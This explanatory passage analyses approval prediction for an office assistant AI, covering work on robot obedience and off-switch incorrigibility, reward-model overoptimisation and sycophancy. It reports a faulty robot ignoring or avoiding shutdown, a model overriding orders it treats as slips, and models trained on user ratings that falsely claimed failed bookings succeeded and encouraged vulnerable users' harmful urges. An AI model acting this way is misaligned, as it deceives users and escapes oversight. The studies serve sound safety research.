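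This is misspecification, meaning the model's possible explanations don't include the true one. The predictor can represent any approval rate for cheap purchases, but her answer depends on the seller, so no single rate is right. More data of the same kind only makes the predictor more confident. After 1,700 approvals of cheap domestic purchases, its estimated approval rate for cheap purchases would be 99.94%.

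A predictor that kept separate counts for each combination of price and country would have no record of cheap foreign purchases, so the same uniform prior would give 50% for the stapler, and the assistant would ask. That predictor has no information about her reason either, but it can detect that the case is new.

### Growing certain of a false explanation

Bayes' rule compares only the explanations included in a model. Suppose a user decides on purchases according to the seller, but the predictor contains only two rules, "she refuses expensive purchases" and "she refuses software", and each assumes she departs from it one time in ten. Over 40 purchases, the price rule matches 38 of her answers and the software rule matches 33. Each extra match multiplies the odds in favour of the price rule by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so five extra matches multiply them by 9⁵, or 59,049. The predictor is then almost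 certain that she decides by price.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind. Under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian model's belief concentrates on whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the process that produces the data, even if every hypothesis is false. The closest hypothesis h is the one with the smallest value of:

D = sum over answers of P(answer) × ln(P(answer) / Pₕ(answer))

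Here P is the true probability of an answer and Pₕ is its probability under the hypothesis. D is zero only when P and Pₕ are equal for every answer. If several hypotheses tie for closest, the belief may keep shifting among them.

Now suppose one cheap purchase in 20 comes from a foreign seller, and the manager always refuses it. The price-only model's closest hypothesis is that she approves 95% of cheap purchases. After 100 cheap purchases, its estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and after 10,000, about 0.2. By then the model puts almost all its probability on rates very close to 95%, although her actual approval rate for cheap purchases is 100% from domestic sellers and 0% from foreign ones.

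This certainty also removes the usual reason to ask. If every model in an ensemble uses only price, each returns about 95%, and the earlier formula for how much her answer would reveal gives a value near zero.

### Why calibration on past cases misses it

In the original record, every cheap purchase came from a domestic seller. If the builder fits the predictor to 160 of the 200 decisions, it will correctly predict the other 40. Temperature scaling would push the predictions even closer to 0% and 100%, because they look too cautious against the record. By the rule of three, 170 correct predictions of approval in a row would put the error rate below about 1.8%, but only for purchases from the same mix.

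A few cheap foreign purchases in the record don't necessarily help, because good calibration on average can hide the model's errors on them, as it did with the software subscriptions. Checking foreign sellers separately would reveal the error, but a builder who thought to do that would probably have already included the seller's country in the model.

### When a robot should disobey

A model that lacks the user's reason can also misread her instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives a bad order. The robot infers her preferences from her orders and takes the action that best fits those preferences. The paper defines the autonomy advantage as the extra value the robot achieves this way, compared with following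 every order.

Suppose a manager orders paper from supplier A 70% of the time and from supplier B 30% of the time. If A is always the better choice and her orders from B are slips, an assistant that has learned this can buy from A every time, and so obeys 70% of her orders. If a right order is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, the assistant averages 10, while following her orders averages 7, so the autonomy advantage is 3.

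Now suppose she orders from B whenever she needs the paper the next day, and the assistant doesn't record urgency. Her orders look the same as before, so the assistant again treats three in ten as slips. But this time all her orders are right. Following them averages 10, second-guessing them averages 7, and the autonomy advantage is −3.

Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot's model is correct and it acts on the average of its updated beliefs about the human's preferences, it does at least as well, on average, as a robot that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human never makes a mistake. As it receives more orders, the first robot comes to follow only orders to take the best action. The less reliable the human is, the more this robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the human wants.

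They also studied how robots respond to the first order. One robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate of her preferences, meaning the preferences that make the order most probable. If the strength of those preferences is limited, this robot follows the first order whenever some preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. It is at least as obedient on that order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences. A robot that also uses a prior may reject an order that its model could explain.

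Sometimes a user's choice isn't the best one under any preferences in the assistant's model. Suppose the assistant can order two, four or six boxes of paper, and its model considers only quantity. Six is best if the manager prefers more paper, and two is best if she prefers less. No preference in the model makes four the single best choice, so when she orders four because that is what fits in the cupboard, the assistant treats her order as a mistake.

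In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues varied how many features the robot's model contained. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had just followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still outperformed robots that always followed orders. The extra features let them explain more of the human's orders, so they treated fewer as mistakes. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to include too many features than too few.

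They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences inferred from that order alone would have led it to take the same action. If too many orders fail this check, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen them for the others. It would detect the problem with the four boxes but not the one with the two suppliers. Buying from B makes sense if the manager prefers B, so every order passes when the robot considers it alone.

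### Errors the robot has no doubts about

Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer, as in the off-switch game, but only if it is uncertain about the right thing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with small invented games. (CIRL is the framework in which a robot learns a human's goals by working with her.)

In one game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot is still unsure about θ and could learn it from the human's orders. But it values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1, so her orders never change its choice.

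In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Those games lower the human's average payoff by 2.5, and she gets at most 2 from any other game, so her average is negative whatever she orders. Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects a higher payoff from continuing.

If the programmers instead force the robot to obey the switch, the human can average 0.9. She orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it starts the risky one. But a faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can find a way to. Carey also tried giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, which made even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down. Another fix compensated the robot for whatever it would lose by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the robot slightly better off.

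Carey also found a case that the test for missing features doesn't catch. The human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model represents both as a single action. The robot predicts her choice perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the worse action every time. The office assistant could do the same if its log recorded each purchase only as "buy pens". The manager always buys pens from a domestic seller, but the assistant could predict every entry correctly and still order pens from abroad.

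Carey chose the numbers in these games to make the robot fail, so the games show that the guarantee can break down, not how often it does. The theorems about obedience and the off switch remain valid, because they assume that the robot updates its beliefs correctly from a correct model. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot that learns preferences shuts down when asked. One is that the robot knows everything the human has observed. The office assistant doesn't meet that condition, because it has no record of the manager's past trouble with foreign returns.

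*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) places Milli and colleagues and Carey on opposite sides of the debate about this kind of deference, but their practical recommendations are fairly close. Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models improve. Carey wants a small, separately checked shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. Nayebi later proved that maximising a single reward cannot meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class, so his agent ranks its safety goals above the task.

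### Detecting a correction that nothing explains

A robot can also check whether any explanation in its model fits what the human did. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents such a method for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. If someone pushes the arm away from her body and the robot has no feature for distance from people, it may detect only that the arm moved nearer the table, and wrongly learn to stay close to the table.

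Their method starts from the noisy-choice model but doesn't assume how noisy the person is. It estimates this from each push. (They use β for reliability, so a high β means little noise.) If some preference in the model makes the push a sensible choice, the estimated β is high. If the push looks random under every preference, β is low. The robot estimates β from the effort the person used:

β = k / (2 × (|u|² − |u*|²))

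Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Someone who wants the arm nearer the table will push it straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. Someone who pushes mostly sideways uses far more effort than she needs to lower the arm, so she probably wants something else.

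The robot then updates its preference weights:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (change in features)

α is the step size. The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and depends largely on how likely it is that the robot's features explain the push. Earlier methods always set w to 1. When nothing explains the push, w is near 0 and the robot learns almost nothing from it. To work out what a given β implies, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told which feature to correct. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's model included that feature.

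They then tested the full method with 12 other participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. In four tasks, the robot carried a cup to a table, holding it too high in two and at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in one height task and one angle task. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, then corrected the robot using both the new method and the older one, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

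The new method brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the target when the robot lacked the relevant feature, but made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning, with less need to undo the effects of their own corrections. But they did not rate the new method significantly better at understanding or completing the task, probably because it mainly stops the robot from learning something false. It still doesn't identify what the person wanted, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot should ideally identify the missing feature too.

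*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop.

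| What people tried to show | Relevant feature in the model? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right preference, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear preference, with low confidence |
| The same, from a different starting point | No | From some demonstrations, a confident but false preference for avoiding the laptop |
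| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | The right preference from all 12 demonstrations together, but not clearly from one |

The third row shows the same problem as the foreign-seller example. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, just as the foreign sellers the manager refused were also selling expensive goods. The robot had an explanation that fitted those paths, so its confidence was high. Other people's paths avoided their bodies but not the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it combined all 12 demonstrations. The method therefore needs varied examples, but the manager's record includes no decisions about cheap goods from foreign sellers or expensive goods from domestic ones.

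The manager can approve or reject a purchase with almost no effort, so the assistant can't measure how efficiently she made her point. An edit can provide similar evidence. If she replaces a $12 stapler from a foreign seller with a $15 one from a domestic seller, a wish to save money can't explain the change, and the assistant should suspect that its model is missing something.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could respond to an unexplained correction by asking for clarification or, in some applications, by ignoring it. Ignoring it would be a poor choice for the office assistant, which should still carry out the manager's instruction about this stapler even if it can't yet learn a general rule from it.

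### A wrong model of how the user decides

The robot can have all the relevant features and still draw wrong inferences if it has an incorrect model of how the human makes decisions. Bobu and colleagues' method can't distinguish this problem from a missing feature, because both make the human's behaviour look random.

Getting the amount of noise wrong may do little harm. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate takes the same actions whatever level of noise it assumes. If it assumes twice as much noise, it estimates every preference to be twice as strong, but their relative strengths don't change. This result doesn't hold for the robot that would be best with a correct model, because the assumed noise affects how much weight that robot gives to its prior.

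Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose the manager refuses three catering orders in March because she wrongly believes the budget has run out. A predictor that assumes she knows the budget will infer that she dislikes the caterer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers a person's preferences together with her false beliefs and her tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. However, a few actions often fit several combinations of these. The manager's three refusals, for instance, fit both a dislike of the caterer and a mistake about the budget.

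*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating a biased person's behaviour as noisy can work so badly that a robot would do better to ignore it and keep its prior. But when the robot had the right model of the bias, biased behaviour could reveal more than perfectly rational behaviour. For example, a rational manager would order a new coffee whether she liked it slightly or a lot, but a manager who exaggerates the nuisance of a delivery would order it only if she liked it a lot. An assistant that knows about her bias can therefore learn more from her order.

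### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, an assistant cannot learn both the manager's preferences and her biases just by watching her, however long it watches. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

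| What the manager wants | How she decides | Her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic sellers | She approves what she wants | Yes to domestic, no to foreign |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit | Yes to domestic, no to foreign |
| Foreign sellers | She always does the opposite of what she wants | Yes to domestic, no to foreign |

More observation can't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict the same choice for every purchase she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict her behaviour perfectly, and show that any reward function still fits it if the observer may choose the planner freely.

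The last two explanations seem absurd, but an observer can't rely on simplicity to reject them both. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A programmer can turn the sensible explanation into its opposite by reversing the reward and the planner, which adds very little to the program. So simplicity hardly distinguishes a manager who wants domestic sellers from one who wants foreign sellers but always acts against her wishes.

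The fixed-habit explanation may even be simpler than the sensible one, because it only has to describe her behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the strength of this effect for each product.

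The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently contrived language the sensible explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this with examples rather than a proof.

All three explanations give the same forecast of the manager's taps, so an assistant that only forecasts them doesn't need to know which is right. The difference matters when the assistant tries to work out what she would want on reflection, or overrides an order as a slip. To call an answer a mistake, the assistant must base its view of what she wanted on more than that answer.

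People judge each other's preferences and biases, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. They mention one early attempt, in which the planner starts as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent.

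The noisy-choice model already includes an assumption of this kind, that people are more likely to choose what they value more. That rules out a manager who always does the opposite of what she wants. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the related point that someone who knows both a person's behaviour and how she departs from rationality can deduce her preferences. In practice, then, the builder needs the right assumptions about her mistakes, and the evidence from permission prompts suggests that the standard assumption is often wrong.

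The manager could also tell the assistant which of her decisions were mistakes. That would help a lot in practice, but it doesn't fully answer the argument, because her statements are also behaviour, and to interpret them the assistant has to assume that she is sincere and understands her own motives. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

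### Finding the missing reason

The most direct remedy is to ask for the reason. When the manager refuses an expensive foreign purchase, the assistant can offer three replies: "too expensive", "wrong seller" and "something else". If price and seller seem equally likely to be the reason, her answer settles which it was. She has refused only 30 purchases, so asking each time would have added only 30 taps. A reason given in a hurry may be incomplete, though, and the assistant still has to work out which other purchases it applies to.

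If she doesn't want to explain her decisions, the assistant can propose a cheap item from a foreign seller to learn whether she objects to the price or the seller. She will approve it if she cares about price and refuse it if she cares about the seller. Another expensive foreign item would teach the assistant almost nothing, because she would refuse it in either case.

Adding features also helps, even before the builder knows which ones matter. The assistant's log already includes the supplier, so the builder can look up the supplier's country, delivery time and returns policy. But ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, and 200 decisions can cover at most a fifth of them. If the predictor keeps separate counts for each combination, the assistant will have to ask about most new kinds of purchase. A model that doesn't count each combination separately would let the assistant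 ask less often, but it relies on assumptions about how the features interact.

A language model can pick up details that nobody listed as features, such as a line in the product description saying that returns go to another country. But its examples still come from a record in which price and country always go together, so it too may treat price as the reason. It can probably also find some explanation for almost any refusal, which makes it harder to notice that the real one is missing. Bobu and colleagues give a similar warning about all models with many possible explanations. Stating the missing information seems to help, as adding a single sentence did in the HorizonBench test described earlier.

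The builder can also give the predictor a "none of these" hypothesis, under which each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. If a refusal has a 1% chance under the price rule and a 50% chance under "none of these", one refusal multiplies the odds of "none of these" relative to the price rule by 50.

This works badly if the predictor applies it to the whole record. The price rule matches all 200 of the manager's decisions, and each match roughly halves the odds of "none of these". Even if the two hypotheses started out equally likely, she would have to refuse 35 cheap purchases in a row before "none of these" became more likely than the price rule. The builder can avoid this by never letting the probability of "none of these" fall below, say, 1%. One refusal of a cheap purchase then raises it to 34%, and a second in a row raises it to 96%. At that point the assistant should stop buying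 cheap items on its own and ask her what it is missing.

This safeguard still needs refusals, and the assistant gets none while it buys staplers without asking. To catch the first purchase she would refuse, it has to compare each new purchase with those in the log, including on details the predictor doesn't use. It should ask her if the seller is from a country that has never appeared among her approved purchases, whatever the predicted probability of approval. Her answer may also show that she cares about where returns go, not the seller's country. She may accept a foreign seller that takes returns at a local address and refuse a domestic one whose returns go to a warehouse abroad.

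## When the assistant picks actions for their predicted approval

The assistant can use the predictor to choose between actions, as well as to check an action it has already proposed. For example, it might write twenty drafts of an email to a supplier, score them all and send the one with the highest predicted approval. This usually gives the office manager a better email than a draft picked at random. But choosing the highest score favours drafts the predictor overrates as well as drafts she would like, so a predictor that is accurate on ordinary drafts can be much less accurate on the chosen ones.

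### How a search selects errors

Suppose the drafts' true quality, meaning how much the manager would like them, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictor's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winning draft's score averages 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.

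How much of that score is real? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for this case:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so the winner's true quality averages half of its score, or 1.32. The other 1.32 is error, although the average error over all twenty drafts is zero.

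| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate | True quality of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in business decisions. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* repeats the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed.

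In the table, adding drafts still improves the winner's true quality. A search does harm when the predictor makes rare, large errors. Suppose one draft in 100 offers to pay the supplier early, which the manager would refuse, and the predictor scores these drafts above all others because they sound friendly. On ordinary drafts, this mistake lowers the predictor's accuracy by one percentage point. But the chance that the winner contains the offer is 18% with 20 drafts, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

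A builder can also create a search by accident, for example by having the assistant rewrite every rejected proposal until the predictor gives it at least a 97% chance of approval. If each rewrite of an unwanted proposal has a 2% chance of passing by mistake, about one in three unwanted proposals will pass within twenty attempts.

### Testing the predictor on its own choices

If the builder halved every score in the twenty-draft example, the winner's score would average 1.32, the same as its average true quality. A predictor with the right correction doesn't overrate its choices on average. But the builder has to know that the correction holds for the highest scores, which ordinary drafts seldom reach. Only about one ordinary draft in 1,700 scores 4.58 or more, so a test on 200 of them would probably include none.

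Pooling results from different tasks can also make a predictor look better at choosing than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language model judge that picked one of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Over all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings, but its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. The overall correlation came largely from differences between prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Similarly, a predictor may learn that the manager approves most emails about toner and few replies to sales letters, but be unable to predict which of two toner emails she would prefer.

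When quality and scores are normally distributed, a search achieves a share of the possible improvement equal to the correlation between them. In the twenty-draft example, both are 71%. Landesberg's judge achieved slightly less than the 27% this rule would suggest, perhaps because its coarse scores tied in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share from 21% to 61%.

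The builder should therefore run the same search the assistant will use, show the manager the drafts it selects before the assistant sends anything, and compare her answers with the predictions. If the assistant later searches through 1,000 drafts instead of 20, the builder needs to test again.

Builders make a similar mistake when they try several versions of a predictor and keep the one that scores best on a small test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models reused the same 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on other questions. With 256 test questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported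 gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The usual margins of error don't solve this problem, because they are no longer valid for an option chosen for its high score (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*).

### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model to get high scores from a reward model. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

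Human ratings were too expensive for measuring the effect carefully, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the small models and checked the results with the gold one. They tried reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself, and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

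gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers depart from the model's ordinary ones. It is the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers fitted the curve on searches with up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results of searches with up to 60,000.

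The gold score would never have fallen if the errors had been independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that the errors must have had a different distribution or that something else was also going wrong. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Penalizing departures from the original model during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

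Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how far a search should go for a given amount of data. In their simplified model, the average improvement over an ordinary answer can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the search may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the current request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further searching can't raise the limit. Even if every answer were relevant, 200 comparisons would limit the improvement to about 3.5 standard deviations, and 2,000 would raise that only to 4.1. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, as the theory predicts.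 The judge was again a reward model, so neither study shows where the peak would be for real people.

### Limiting the search, penalties and ensembles

A builder can stop the search before true quality peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as the search grows. The peak is therefore fairly easy to find if the builder has true ratings for a sample of answers.

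They also tested a softer rule that picks high-scoring answers more often but doesn't always pick the highest. In one simulation, the reward model was right except that it ranked its top 5% of answers in reverse. With about 50 candidates or more, the best setting of the softer rule gave a true reward about 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring answer. When the reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was to ignore it.

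Another method lowers the score of unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so its error can serve as a penalty:

adjusted score = reward score − λ × prediction error

λ sets the strength of the penalty. A 3-billion-parameter language model generated up to 512 answers to each question in three sets of reasoning problems. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

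| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the harm from a long search on all three sets, although the researchers had trained it only on GSM8K questions. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so the reward model was probably a poor guide there.

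With such a penalty, the office assistant would favour emails like those the manager already knows and pass over some good but unusual ones. The penalty also misses unfamiliar features that the predictor ignores. If the predictor uses only price, a cheap stapler from a foreign seller looks entirely familiar and gets no penalty.

An ensemble can also reduce the overestimate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error of an average:

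Var(average error) = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)/J × ρ)

J is the number of predictors, σ² is the variance of each one's error, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If five predictors each have an error variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.5, their average has an error variance of 0.6. In the twenty-draft example, averaging the predictions raises the winner's true quality from 1.32 to 1.48 and lowers the overestimate from 1.32 to 0.89. Even an unlimited number of such predictors would leave an overestimate of 0.76.

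Disagreement between the predictors can't reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can measure those errors, so a builder needs outside evidence of quality, such as the manager's own answers.

They also tested five reward models on mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Averaging all five models' scores, rather than using one model, raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and lowered the overestimate by 0.107 on the study's scoring scale. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly chose better answers than the plain average. The answers came from a very small language model that got only 3% of them right, so the size of the benefit may differ elsewhere.

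### When the prediction is right and approval is the wrong target

All these methods are meant to make predicted approval match actual approval. They don't help when the manager would approve an action that is bad for her. Suppose she approves orders more often when the request gives the price per box and leaves out the total. A perfect predictor will correctly give the request without the total a higher probability of approval. An assistant that writes several versions and sends the highest-scoring one will then stop telling her the total.

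Even when a user answers carefully, the answer depends on how the assistant words the request. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study, for example, shared data they wrongly thought a task needed. An assistant that optimises for approval would tend to describe everything it asks for as necessary.

The builder can reduce this influence by fixing the format of every request, so that the total price always appears and the assistant can't reword the description to make approval more likely. But the assistant still chooses which orders to propose, and it may favour ones that look better on the screen than they turn out to be when delivered.

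### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

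The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the release hadn't caught the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model, so it was unlikely to expose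 a fault in those ratings.

This account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called it an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and didn't publish a comparison without the rating signal. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and let users control more of the model's behaviour.

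### Models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they updated the model towards the behaviour that had earned good ratings. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test situations, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

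In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. They rated the model badly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage them from travelling. The office assistant could learn the same thing from a failed toner order. If the manager rates its message on the day of the order, "Your toner is on its way" gets a better rating than the truth. The false message would be less likely to get a good rating if the manager rated it after the delivery date.

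In another setting, users treated the model as a therapist and told it about urges such as using drugs. Some gave it good ratings when it encouraged them to act on those urges. Even when only 2% of users responded like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly show the problem.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

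Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. They also wrote background details suggesting that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent, so the model had clear cues to learn from. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such users, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

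### Does remembering a user increase flattery?

An assistant that keeps a profile of its user has more such cues and more opinions to agree with. In May 2025, OpenAI said memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. Three later studies found larger effects.

Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without those conversations as context. Models tended to agree too readily when given the context, and the largest increases came with stored summaries of the user, including a 45% increase for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the context was synthetic and not about the user, so personal information can't explain the whole effect. Models reflected users' viewpoints more often only when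 they could infer those viewpoints from the context.

*PersistBench* (2026) reports a control test of five models with memory switched off. Sycophancy fell substantially in every model, but they still failed about 30% of the 200 cases on average. The language model that judged the answers saw the stored memories even when the tested models did not, so it may have mistaken some chance agreement for sycophancy and overstated the failure rate.

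*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with giving the model the earlier conversations. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store. Perhaps a short note such as "thinks supplier A is cheapest" leaves out the doubts the user expressed.

The assistant should still close the manager's email drafts with "Thanks", as she prefers, but her belief that supplier A is cheapest shouldn't change the prices it reports. A builder can store tastes and beliefs separately and leave the beliefs out when the assistant checks a fact.

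### Should approval be the target?

Despite these results, a user's approvals are still among the best evidence of what she wants, so an assistant shouldn't disregard them when pursuing what she would want on reflection. They concern real actions, she knows things about her work that the assistant doesn't, and she can see and dispute the record. Even after the withdrawal, OpenAI called the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal "often useful" and user feedback "critical" to its decisions.

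Overriding what a user approves in favour of her supposed deeper preferences is also risky. Suppose the manager regularly approves doughnuts for the Friday meeting, and the assistant concludes that she would want fruit if she thought about it. If she objects, the assistant can treat her objection as another lapse, so nothing she says can prove it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that we can't tell a person's preferences from her mistakes by her behaviour alone, so the assistant's conclusion depends on assumptions that somebody else chose. That person may prefer fruit or make money from selling it. And even if the manager would regret the doughnuts, she has the right to choose them.

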